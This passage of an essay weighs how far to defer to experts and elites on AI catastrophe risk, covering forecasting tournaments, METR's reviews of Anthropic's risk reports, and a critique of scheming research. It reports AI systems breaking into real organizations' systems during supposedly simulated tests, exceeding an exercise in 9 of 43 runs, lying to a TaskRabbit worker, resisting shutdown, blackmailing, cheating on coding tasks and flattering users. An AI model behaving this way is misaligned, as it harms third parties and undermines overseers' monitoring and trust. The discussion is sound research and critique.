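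Lewis, crediting the philosopher Will MacAskill, adds that some contrarians with good records may just be lucky. Suppose 1,000 people each make five bold claims, and each claim has a 10% chance of being right. About nine of them will get at least three right by luck alone, and they are the ones we'll hear about. It's therefore safer to judge contrarians by the predictions they made after they became famous.

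### When looking competent is cheap

Writing a paper that looked professional used to take months and some knowledge of the subject, so a paper's appearance was modest evidence about its author. AI has made this evidence much weaker, because a chatbot can remove the words in all capitals and the comparisons to Galileo, cite the right literature, and write a reasonable section on objections.

On October 1, 2026, arXiv, the website where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists share papers before publication, limited each person to two submissions a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) explains that AI tools have put in doubt the old "practical limit" on how fast anyone could produce papers. Monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while the staff work out better practices. The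 science blogger telescoper (2026) blames most of the growth on AI, which lets authors flood the site with boilerplate, and expects large collaborations to get around the cap by having different co-authors submit.

Not all the extra papers are bad, so producing a lot is no longer a reliable sign of a crank. Avasthi (2026), who opposes the cap, argues that a scientist with AI tools can now get from a question to a result in days, and that human moderators' time shouldn't determine how much science gets recorded. If research is now that fast, Yudkowsky's limit may need raising, because he assumed each advance would take years of work.

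But a polished paper is no longer a reliable sign of a pioneer either. If AI helped 40% of unsound alarms pass the tests instead of 10%, a pass would raise the chance of soundness from 0.5% to only about 1%. Tests that depend on the text alone, such as whether the author answers objections, will weaken most. A chatbot can't make a prediction come true or supply a ten-year record of admitted mistakes. Specialists can still study a claim and change their minds, though they now have many more claims to consider.

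## Whom to defer to when no expert field exists

A warning can pass every test for cranks and still have only a small chance of being right, so people can't use the tests to decide how worried to be. Someone who distrusts their own reasoning and has no experts to ask could defer to people with good general judgment. The philosopher Nick Beckstead worked out a way to do this in *Common sense as a prior* (2013).

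### Elite common sense

*Elite common sense* is Beckstead's term for the combined reasoning standards of people who are trustworthy by widely accepted signs, such as success in science or business. His method has three steps:

1. Find out what these people believe about the question.
2. Identify the information and analysis that you can add.
3. Work out what they would conclude from it, and adopt a similar view.

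As a rough guide, he suggests including the top 10% of people with an Ivy League education or its equivalent. He could have picked the 20 smartest people he had ever met, but they would probably have shared his blind spots. He could also have picked a hundred heads of state, but he'd have had a hard time guessing what they thought.

The third step lets you disagree with nearly everyone if you think they would change their minds if they saw your evidence. But their standards determine how strong that evidence is. Suppose they give a claim a 1% chance, and you find supporting evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 by your standards. That would make the claim about 50% likely. If the ratio is only 5 by their standards, you should believe the claim is only about 5% likely.

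Beckstead recommends checking your guess about what they'd conclude by trying to convince some of them. Winning the argument isn't enough, because the world's smartest creationist could easily beat an ordinary high school student in a debate about evolution, and the student should hardly change their mind.

He also gives more weight to people's conclusions than to their stated reasons. Villagers in Java used to treat a child's night blindness by dripping juice from a roasted lamb's liver into the child's eyes and then feeding the child the liver. The liver is rich in vitamin A, which the children needed, but the villagers didn't think of the meal as part of the treatment. People can do the right thing for the wrong reason when they have had many chances to see what works. Nobody has had such chances with human extinction, so a trusted person's conclusion about it is worth little more than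 the reasoning behind it.

People guided by elite common sense would usually defer to physicists about physics, and partly to economists about economics. Where there are no plausible experts, Beckstead thinks what generally trustworthy people would say matters more. He criticizes those who act as if an open question lets them think whatever they want. When he challenges people with confident, unusual opinions about the best way to tax, they usually reply that people are bad at thinking about the question, but they rarely explain why they are an exception.

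Suspending judgment doesn't avoid the problem either. He notices that people who say they don't know how their actions affect the distant future often act as if the effect were almost zero, which is a precise and unusual opinion.

Beckstead applied this to his own friends on the forum LessWrong and in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. He thought elites would take these communities more seriously if they knew more about them, but not enough to justify high confidence in many of the communities' stranger views.

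### Elites who have no reason to be right

Beckstead's method has a weakness that he partly concedes. He expects people to try harder to be accurate when it serves their present interests, as it does with their jobs and families, than when the risks and rewards are very distant. In 2013, AI catastrophe was a very distant risk. An executive who dismissed it as science fiction had probably thought about it only briefly and would lose nothing by being wrong.

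Beckstead replies that how much you should defer to elites depends on how reliable they are compared with you. If the 2008 financial crisis showed that traders are bad at pricing derivatives, that's no reason to trust your own prices unless you are less prone to the same mistakes. So before giving elites less weight on AI, you need evidence that you are trying harder to be right, ideally evidence that would convince other people too.

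Your best guess depends on how reliable elites are compared with you, but how sure of it you can be depends on how reliable you both are in absolute terms. If elites say 1% and your own study says 50%, trusting both equally gives about 9% (averaging in log odds), however unreliable you both are. If each estimate has a precision of 1, a range of one typical error either way runs from about 5% to 17%. If each has a precision of 0.25, it runs from about 2% to 29%. So learning that elites haven't thought about a question is mostly a reason to be less sure of any answer, including your own.

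### Who counts as elite?

In the comments on *Common sense as a prior*, Wei Dai described the failure of the copy protection on Blu-ray discs. Several film studios chose Blu-ray because of this system, which one analyst expected to take ten years to crack. Somebody broke it about a month after the first discs using it came out. Dai suspected that most professional cryptographers privately thought such systems were hopeless, but that the consultants advising the executives had no reason to say so.

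Beckstead answered that opinions the executives couldn't discover weren't yet part of elite common sense. He said they should have asked what a broad group of smart people would think, though this might have given them the wrong answer. Yudkowsky worried that people could always redefine the elite after learning which group was right. He would have asked Bruce Schneier, a well-known cryptographer.

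Yudkowsky also imagined asking physicists about AI safety, but only those who accept the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which he considers obviously correct. He thought this would be a sensible way to find good reasoners, but he saw that someone else would accuse him of picking gullible physicists. Beckstead said this test would break his rules, because few people regard belief in many worlds as a sign of trustworthiness, and that people should choose their signs in advance and stick to them. Yudkowsky thought the rules would be more honest if they just told people to take their best guess about whom to trust.

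Choosing a trustworthy group takes judgment, as Yudkowsky says. But if you choose the group before you know its opinion, it is much harder to pick one just because it agrees with you.

Yudkowsky was happier using elite opinion as a starting point than as the final answer. He suggested that elites might assign a 40% probability to quantum mechanics involving only a single world, and that the arguments should lower this to below 1%. Another commenter objected that great physicists had argued about the question for almost a century without reaching a consensus. Under Beckstead's third step, someone could make such a large change only if people they trust would make it too.

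Yudkowsky's remaining objection was that prominent AI researchers were very poorly motivated to find good answers about safety. He also ridiculed the idea that they would start to reason carefully once the danger got closer. Later events provide some evidence about that implied prediction.

### An imagined panel

When people find no peers on a question, Gregory Lewis instead suggests that they imagine a large group of people at least as reasonable as themselves who have looked into it, and ask whether that group would agree with them. This removes the problem of elites who haven't thought about the question, because everyone in the imagined group has.

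But the panel exists only in your head, so whatever convinces you will probably convince it too, and it can't raise an objection that hasn't occurred to you. It's mainly useful for noticing methods that other people would distrust, as Lewis did with his estimate of the good a doctor does.

When two groups of possible experts disagree, Lewis suggests checking whether they have talked to each other and who changed their minds. In the early 1940s, most explosives specialists would have said that nobody could make a bomb many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones, and physicists on the Manhattan Project would have disagreed. If some of the explosives specialists had met the physicists and come away convinced, an outsider could have learned which group to believe without studying physics.

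### Four months of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute came close to assembling Lewis's panel. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October with 169 people, some of them experts on particular risks and the rest superforecasters. Participants first made forecasts on their own, then discussed their reasons in teams and revised their forecasts. The institute offered money for both accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations.

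Nobody could wait until 2100 to pay the winners. For questions about the years after 2030, the institute therefore used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for correctly predicting what the other forecasters will say. Hadshar, who wrote up the results on AI with the institute, gives these medians:

| Event caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
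| The same, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Human extinction (fewer than 5,000 survivors), by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| The same, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts thought extinction by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. But when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. A donor could have followed either group and done much the same thing.

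The people with the best reciprocal scores were less worried. Among the top fifth of the AI experts, only five people, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.24%. The scores measure how well someone knows other people's opinions, which may be wrong, so a good score isn't necessarily a reason to trust someone more. Superforecasters did better mainly at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they already knew.

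Both groups may also have been atypical. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* cited figures from the full report. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk.

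The readers also noticed that, in a separate survey of the public, people who stated the risk of extinction as odds, such as 1 in a million, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who used percentages. An employee of the institute expected this to matter less for superforecasters and experts, who are more used to probabilities or had already thought about the subject. Still, most of the public evidently had no number in mind until they were asked, and the same may be true of many successful people whose common sense Beckstead would consult.

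The debate hardly changed anyone's mind. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say this would be puzzling if the participants were carefully weighing evidence. It is less puzzling if they were looking for support for what they already believed, which is easier when no result can prove them wrong for decades. Two findings favor this explanation: the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

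A simpler explanation is that the debate wasn't very good. One participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. They described their team as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames.

### A smaller and longer argument

The institute tried again in 2023 with 22 people who strongly disagreed. Eleven were worried experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in effective altruism. The eleven skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. They all spent eight weeks reading, writing to each other and talking on video calls. The median skeptic put in 80 hours, and the median worried participant put in 31.

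The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the arguments hadn't caused even these changes. Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result.

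The two groups also largely agreed about how capable AI would become. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. But the skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often wiped out less intelligent ones. The skeptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median skeptic said 2450 and the median worried participant said 2045.

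By Beckstead's test, the worried group did badly, because they had eight weeks with smart, diligent people and barely changed their views. The skeptics hardly did better, but the institute had picked both groups for their disagreement, so neither was likely to be persuaded easily. Lewis's method depends on seeing who converts whom, so it doesn't help when neither group converts the other.

An outsider who gives the two groups equal weight still has to choose how to average their estimates. The simple average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while averaging their log-odds gives about 1.7%, a sixfold difference. There is no agreed way to choose between these methods.

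### How the short-term forecasts turned out

Some of the tournament's forecasts have now come due. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of its 172 questions, four of them about how well AI would do on tests:

| What AI achieved | Chance superforecasters gave it | Chance experts gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
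| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off every time. On the Olympiad question, the experts gave the real outcome almost four times the probability the superforecasters did.

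This is a good reason to prefer the experts on the speed of AI progress, but a weaker reason to prefer them on extinction. Experts were too optimistic about other technologies. The median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. If experts tend to be optimistic about the technology they study, the AI experts may have been right partly because they study the one that advanced quickly.

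Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. On average, individuals in both groups did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, which supports Beckstead's preference for a broad group over a few impressive individuals. But people who did well on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about the long-term risks than people who did badly, so the results can't show whose estimate of extinction risk to trust.

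Forecasts can still show which way to adjust. After the tournament, 78 superforecasters estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 assuming that AI able to replace human labor cheaply arrives by 2070. Their median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. If the superforecasters were wrong only about when such AI will arrive, correcting that would raise their estimate to about 1%, still far below the experts'.

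### Newer panels

The superforecasters have since changed their minds about timing. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question it had asked the same superforecasters and experts nine months earlier. Both groups now expected AI to matter more by 2040, and the superforecasters had moved about twice as far as the experts. In the institute's figures, the superforecasters' median date for AI that can do nearly all non-physical professional work, if it comes this century, is now 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050.

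The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts that its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) made in May and June 2026. The median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10% of people within five years was 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and 10% if it progresses rapidly. For a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, the experts' median was 62%, close to the superforecasters' 70%.

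Surveys of this kind are easy to misread. On some questions, panelists predict what other panelists will eventually say, because there is no other way to settle them. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* complained that the institute had misdescribed the answers to one such question, and the institute corrected the report.

### Why markets can't price extinction

A prediction market doesn't always remove the need to decide whom to trust, even though its prices combine the opinions of everyone willing to risk money. For example, a contract that pays $100 in 2100 if humanity is extinct would be worthless even if extinction were likely, because nobody would be alive to collect.

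The opposite contract, which pays $100 if humanity survives, doesn't help us estimate the risk of extinction. An ordinary bond that pays $100 in 2100 also pays only if there are people around to receive it, so the two should cost about the same whether the risk is 0.1% or 20%.

A worried person could instead take money from a skeptic now and promise to pay back more if everyone survives. That is a loan, and its terms would depend mostly on whether the skeptic expects to be repaid.

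In theory, fear of extinction could still raise interest rates, because people who expect to die have less reason to save. But a 10% chance of extinction by 2100, spread evenly over the years, would add only about 0.14 percentage points to annual rates, too little to distinguish from the effects of inflation, government borrowing and faster growth. Markets can price events that traders would survive to profit from, such as an AI company's earnings or a costly cyberattack, so they are more useful for judging how fast AI is progressing than whether it will kill everyone.

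### Elite opinion in 2013

Someone who applied Beckstead's three steps to AI catastrophe in 2013 would have found that most widely trusted people had expressed no opinion. The AAAI panel had been skeptical, while some of the most-cited AI researchers, when polled, gave an existential catastrophe an average chance of 8%. Most likely, elites thought the danger was remote and hadn't considered it much.

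The second step would have added the arguments of Good, Omohundro and others. For the third, the person would have had to guess what sensible people would think of these arguments after a fair hearing. Those people would probably have found the arguments interesting, doubted the longer chains of reasoning, and agreed that somebody should study the subject. That guess fits the popularity of the 2015 open letter, which asked for research without predicting catastrophe.

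So in 2013 the method would have supported spending some money on research and believing that the chance of catastrophe was perhaps a few percent or less, but not Yudkowsky's level of alarm. Beckstead thinks the case for ignoring elites is strongest when a bet has a large upside, has little downside, and will soon prove right or wrong. Research on AI safety had the first two features, but nobody expected to learn soon whether the bet was right.

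### Elite opinion in late 2026

A person who takes the first step today, and starts from elite common sense, should start out worried about AI, which is a very different answer from before. Heads of government, legislators and the leaders of AI companies openly discuss the danger of losing control of AI, and a majority of AI researchers in one recent survey wanted to slow or stop the most advanced work.

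How much weight these opinions deserve depends partly on why they changed. Arguments alone probably didn't change them, since the main ones were already in print by 2013. The tournament's participants hardly changed their views after four months of debate, but superforecasters raised their expectations of AI considerably after nine months of watching it improve. The skeptics in the 2023 project said in advance that demonstrations of dangerous abilities, such as an AI copying itself or avoiding shutdown, would persuade them, but theory would not.

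Following events is a good way to form opinions. Fast progress is evidence that powerful AI is coming sooner, and it removes the main reason the AAAI panel was calm. It is weaker evidence that such AI would escape human control, because that depends on how the systems behave.

Politicians gain less from following each other. In the 2023 project, one of the best predictors of whether people in either group would change their minds was whether their peers did. Lewis shows how this distorts an average. Suppose three people study a question separately and reach 80%, 40% and 40%, which average 53%. If the second person hears the first one's answer and moves to 60% before telling anyone, the average rises to 60%, although nobody has learned anything new. Among hundreds of leaders who read the same news and consult the same few companies, the distortion could be much larger. Lewis recommends that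 people report what their own evidence suggests separately from what they believe after considering other people's views, but politicians rarely do.

Leaders also have other reasons for what they say. A company's warnings about its own product can advertise the product's power, and a legislator may be responding to voters who are worried about jobs. Government action can be just as hard to interpret. In June 2026 the United States used an export-control order to suspend foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, but the order could easily reflect fear of foreign hackers rather than fear of extinction.

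Yudkowsky was therefore too pessimistic if he expected prominent people to ignore the danger as it approached, though they may not be reasoning about it any more carefully. They have more reason to be careful than they had in 2013, because AI now affects elections, profits and national security within their own careers. Among elites, the best people to defer to are those who changed their minds before their colleagues did, can name the step in the argument that persuaded them, and had something to lose by saying so.

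## Whether to wait for experts, and what to do once they exist

Holden Karnofsky argued in 2021 that people who find no experts worth deferring to on AI shouldn't wait until some exist. He thought there was more than a 10% chance that AI would transform the world by 2036, and he admitted that no field of experts studied the question. He wasn't sure it suited an academic field, since forecasting AI seemed to him more like predicting an election than studying how governments work.

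### Karnofsky's case for acting early

Karnofsky describes a skeptic he has some sympathy with. The skeptic finds the idea that we live in the most important century too wild, and suspects that people who believe it are deluding themselves. The skeptic also doubts their own ability to judge the arguments, and notices that the people discussing them form a small, homogeneous and insular group. So the skeptic asks Karnofsky to come back when hundreds or thousands of experts have criticized each other's work and reached a consensus like the one on climate change.

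Karnofsky agrees that the group is small and insular, but he thinks there may not be time to wait. If greenhouse gas emissions had only recently begun to rise, and climate science didn't exist yet, it would be a bad idea to wait decades for the field to form before cutting emissions.

This argument works better for cheap measures than for expensive ones. Suppose there's a 5% chance that a danger is real. If it is, acting now would prevent $100 billion of damage, while acting in ten years, after experts have settled the matter, would prevent only $40 billion. For a program that costs $1 billion, the expected gains in billions are

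act now: 0.05 × 100 − 1 = 4

wait: 0.05 × (40 − 1) ≈ 2

Acting now is better, even though people who wait pay only if the danger turns out to be real. But if the program costs $10 billion, acting now loses $5 billion on average, while waiting gains $1.5 billion. These invented numbers show how a shortage of time could justify research and planning without justifying something much more costly, such as a long ban.

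Karnofsky also hopes that taking the idea seriously will help people discover what's wrong with it. He cites Cunningham's Law, the saying that the best way to get a right answer is to post a wrong one. When he and his colleagues first took the arguments to AI researchers and economists, they couldn't state them precisely enough for anyone to refute. They then produced detailed reports and paid for reviews, and in his view the idea survived. He thinks that if there are better critics who find the idea too silly to discuss, making it more influential might provoke them to answer.

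Something like this happened in 2025, when Barnett and colleagues, who had complained that the case for AI catastrophe had no standard version, wrote a long rebuttal after Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published a book-length version. But an influential idea attracts employees and donors, who have reasons to resist a refutation. Publishing a precise argument gets most of the benefit of Cunningham's Law without requiring anyone to act on the argument first.

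Karnofsky's last reason is that if you ignore every claim that lacks an expert consensus, you're essentially guaranteed never to be among the first to act on a hugely important problem. That's true, but people can also act early on a false alarm, as some did with the famines Ehrlich predicted. Karnofsky accepts some risk of self-delusion in order to act when it matters most. He recommends digging hard for a flaw before accepting a claim, and says that if you find none, the lack of a consensus isn't a good enough reason to dismiss it. This advice depends on your ability to find flaws, which his skeptic doubted.

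Some readers who set out in 2022 to find fault with the essay thought Karnofsky's forecasts were consistent with the reports he cited, but wanted him to explain how much weight he gave each report. They also warned that confident forecasts of imminent AI could lead companies to rush to build it first and spend less on safety, which could happen whether or not the forecasts were correct.

### Working on an idea without believing it

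Gregory Lewis, who thinks people should nearly always defer, agrees that somebody has to do original work. If everyone copied the consensus, nobody would correct it. Lewis quotes Scott Sumner, the economist Yudkowsky relied on about Japan. Sumner sees himself as a "worker ant" who nudges economists toward the truth by arguing for his own view of monetary policy. But he says that if someone like him became dictator, that person should carry out the consensus policy, because an outside observer would have no reason to prefer Sumner's view to Paul Krugman's.

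By this standard, a researcher could spend a career on AI catastrophe while thinking it only 3% likely, but shouldn't impose a policy that would make sense only if it were 50% likely. Karnofsky would probably accept much of this, since even a small chance of catastrophe can justify a lot of work. He and Lewis differ more on what to believe. Karnofsky became more confident as he studied the arguments and found no flaw, whereas Lewis would want to know whether other reasonable people had become more confident too.

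Lewis admits that his approach may be psychologically hard. Few people want to spend years on an idea they expect to be a dead end, and researchers may need some overconfidence to do their best work. He suggests having eccentric people look for new ideas and more level-headed people judge them. In 2021 the study of AI catastrophe had plenty of people looking for ideas but too few independent judges.

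### The field that appeared after 2023

Karnofsky could now go back to his skeptic, because governments have brought experts together to study the risks of advanced AI. In November 2023 the British government founded what is now the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Governments also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, whose first full edition came out in January 2025. Yoshua Bengio, who had once worried about fear-mongering, chaired it, and about 100 experts contributed. They reported that experts disagreed about whether humans would lose control of AI, with some calling it implausible and others likely.

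AI companies have safety teams that publish their own assessments. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which Karnofsky himself co-wrote, concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of the company's Claude models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. There are also outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the danger from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which took part in the pilot assessment behind the report.

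So by late 2026 many people earned a living by working on the question and criticized each other's answers in public. It's less clear that they gain by being right. The table gives a rough judgment of what each group stands to gain.

| Group | Reward for a correct answer | Reward for a convenient answer |
|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | Officials keep relying on their tests | Companies keep giving them early access to models |
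| International AI Safety Report | The contributors protect their scientific reputations | Many governments and experts will accept cautious wording |
| Outside evaluators | A name for accuracy is most of what they have to offer | Companies invite them back |
| Company safety teams | They catch faults before an expensive accident | Their employer can release the model on time |

When people get smaller claims wrong, events now show it quickly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during security tests that were supposed to be simulations. The company announced three of these cases in July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a fourth in transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic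 then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

In 2012, nobody could have been shown to be wrong about AI risk within six weeks. That is possible now, but only for claims about things like what a model did last month. An estimate that the chance of extinction is 1%, or 60%, is as hard to refute as it was then.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's treatment of Anthropic may be the best test of whether the new field criticizes its own members. In May 2026, METR reviewed an Anthropic report arguing that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research, and said the report didn't adequately support its conclusion (METR 2026).

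Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses eight main claims to argue that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through *misalignment*, meaning goals or behavior that their developers didn't intend. Anthropic lists several ways it could be wrong, such as that its models might recognize tests more often than it thinks. The report also includes a review by Claude, which is hard to count as independent.

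Three METR researchers reviewed this part of the report in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk as of July was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the private version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

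This is useful criticism, but it also makes the reassurance temporary. If the models were safe because they weren't capable enough, the verdict is weak evidence that the next ones will be safe.

The review had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers say they didn't change any conclusions.

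METR got much more access for its next project, which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on it, held about fifteen interviews, and saw internal data on staffing and computing power. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That aim is reasonable, especially to anyone worried about AI moving too fast, but the redactions mean that outsiders can't check METR's reasoning and have to decide whether to trust METR.

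The blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has few staff, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever access it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those employees. SE Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside.

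In METR's defense, it took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it got free use of the company's models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially, and names other organizations Anthropic is working with. METR has also kept disagreeing with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepts that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but says Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

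An outsider can use METR's findings without settling how independent it is. If a reviewer has friends at a company and depends on its goodwill, their criticism is stronger evidence than their approval, because they had reasons to keep quiet. So METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring deserve more weight than its agreement that the risk was low.

### People who were worried before they joined

Many people who study AI catastrophe chose the subject because they were already worried about it. Lewis describes a similar problem in the philosophy of religion. Most philosophers are atheists, but most philosophers of religion, who spend the most time on the arguments for God, are theists. Perhaps the arguments are better than other philosophers realize, or perhaps believers are more likely to choose the subject. Lewis largely discounts the specialists' opinion because of the second possibility.

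Suppose 10,000 students read the arguments for worrying about AI, 500 of them are convinced, and those 500 go to work in the field. A survey of the field will find nearly everyone worried, although 95% of the people who read the arguments weren't convinced. If 5,000 had been convinced and joined, the survey would look the same. To learn how persuasive the arguments are, we'd need to ask everyone who considered them fairly, including those who went into other work.

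Lewis worried about this in his own work on catastrophic biological risks, where hardly anyone else was working. He feared that the opinions of the first few people to work in the area might shape all of it, whether or not they were right.

The pattern may be weakening for AI. Transformer reports that applications to one large training program for safety researchers rose about twentyfold in three years, and some of the newcomers presumably care more about having an interesting job than about saving the world. They are less likely to have made up their minds in advance, but wanting the job gives them a new reason not to conclude that there's nothing to study.

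Money and friendship connect much of the field. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. METR began as a project of another nonprofit, whose founder had worked at OpenAI. By the time of the article, that founder was head of safety at a US government center and married to a senior adviser at Coefficient. Transformer discloses that its own main funder is Coefficient, which makes Transformer's criticism more credible.

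Its sources generally thought that people handled these conflicts in good faith. Still, the ties make it hard to tell how many opinions are independent. If a funder, an evaluator and a company researcher all say the same thing, they may have formed that view together.

Companies' control over publication probably biases the evidence in the other direction. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff checked research for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. A former researcher there said it was much easier to make claims about how good AI would be than about its downsides. So the field may recruit people who are too worried and then publish results that are too reassuring. There's no reason to expect these biases to cancel out, and nobody has measured either.

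Companies don't always hide bad news, however. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through several embarrassing admissions in Anthropic's August report, including that the company had trained a model directly on misaligned behavior during a production run and that unmonitored AI agents had access to sensitive resources. Outsiders still can't know what the company left out, but a report written purely for show would probably have omitted these admissions.

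Defenders of the field's informality also point to its speed. The head of Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months in this field is like three years in most others. Researchers who post results online can get detailed criticism within days, though much of it comes from people who share their assumptions.

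### Lessons from the chimpanzees

The most detailed criticism of the field's methods came from twelve researchers at the British government's own institute. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares studies of *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

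The ape research looked successful at first. Washoe, a chimpanzee, learned 132 signs, and on seeing a swan she signed "water bird". But her trainers had raised her like a child and mostly wrote down what impressed them. Herb Terrace, a psychologist who was teaching a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, recorded and counted everything instead. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it. One of Nim's most famous "sentences" used 16 signs to ask for an orange over and over. After Terrace published his results, funding for the research disappeared.

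Summerfield and colleagues see similar problems in research on AI scheming, including its reliance on anecdotes. In a famous story, GPT-4 hires a worker through the website TaskRabbit and falsely tells him it is blind so that he will solve a test meant to keep out bots. People who retell it often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model.

Many studies also lack a proper comparison. In one, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. They presented this as a warning that AI systems might hide their abilities, but it could equally show that AI systems follow instructions. In other studies, researchers give a model two conflicting goals, such as finishing its task and shutting itself down, and report that it sometimes resists shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a model might waver in the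 same way, without alarming anyone, if you told it to recommend one dessert and then told it that another was better.

They think the field also lacks a theory of what would count as evidence. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares cite cases of AI systems blackmailing people, cheating on coding tasks and flattering users as signs that AI has alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that all three behaviors are distinctly human. More examples of bad behavior won't settle the dispute until each side names something that it expects to see and the other doesn't.

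Summerfield and colleagues say they want better methods because they take the risk of scheming seriously, and they don't conclude that it is impossible or even unlikely in future models. They also credit researchers with sharing their data and code, and say that more studies now use comparison groups. The comparison with apes is limited because chimpanzees didn't get better at language every few months, as AI models do. A debunking of the AI models of 2024 may not hold for those of 2026, whereas Terrace's debunking of claims about chimpanzees in the 1970s still holds for chimpanzees today.

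Newer evidence avoids some of these faults. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which the institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. The institute reported both what happened and how often, and published its own investigation alongside Anthropic's. But the testers had given the model a hacking task and internet access, with its usual safeguards turned off. In the four earlier incidents, Anthropic found recklessness but no attempt at concealment, so those cases are evidence of a real problem but not of scheming.

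### Which answers to accept

An outsider in late 2026 should usually defer to the new field about what it has measured. Someone who privately believes that AI models can't break into computers, or never exceed their instructions, should give that belief up. Deferring includes accepting the uncertainty in a measurement. Nine runs out of 43 is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate under those conditions could easily be from about 11% to 35%. The rate in ordinary use could be very different.

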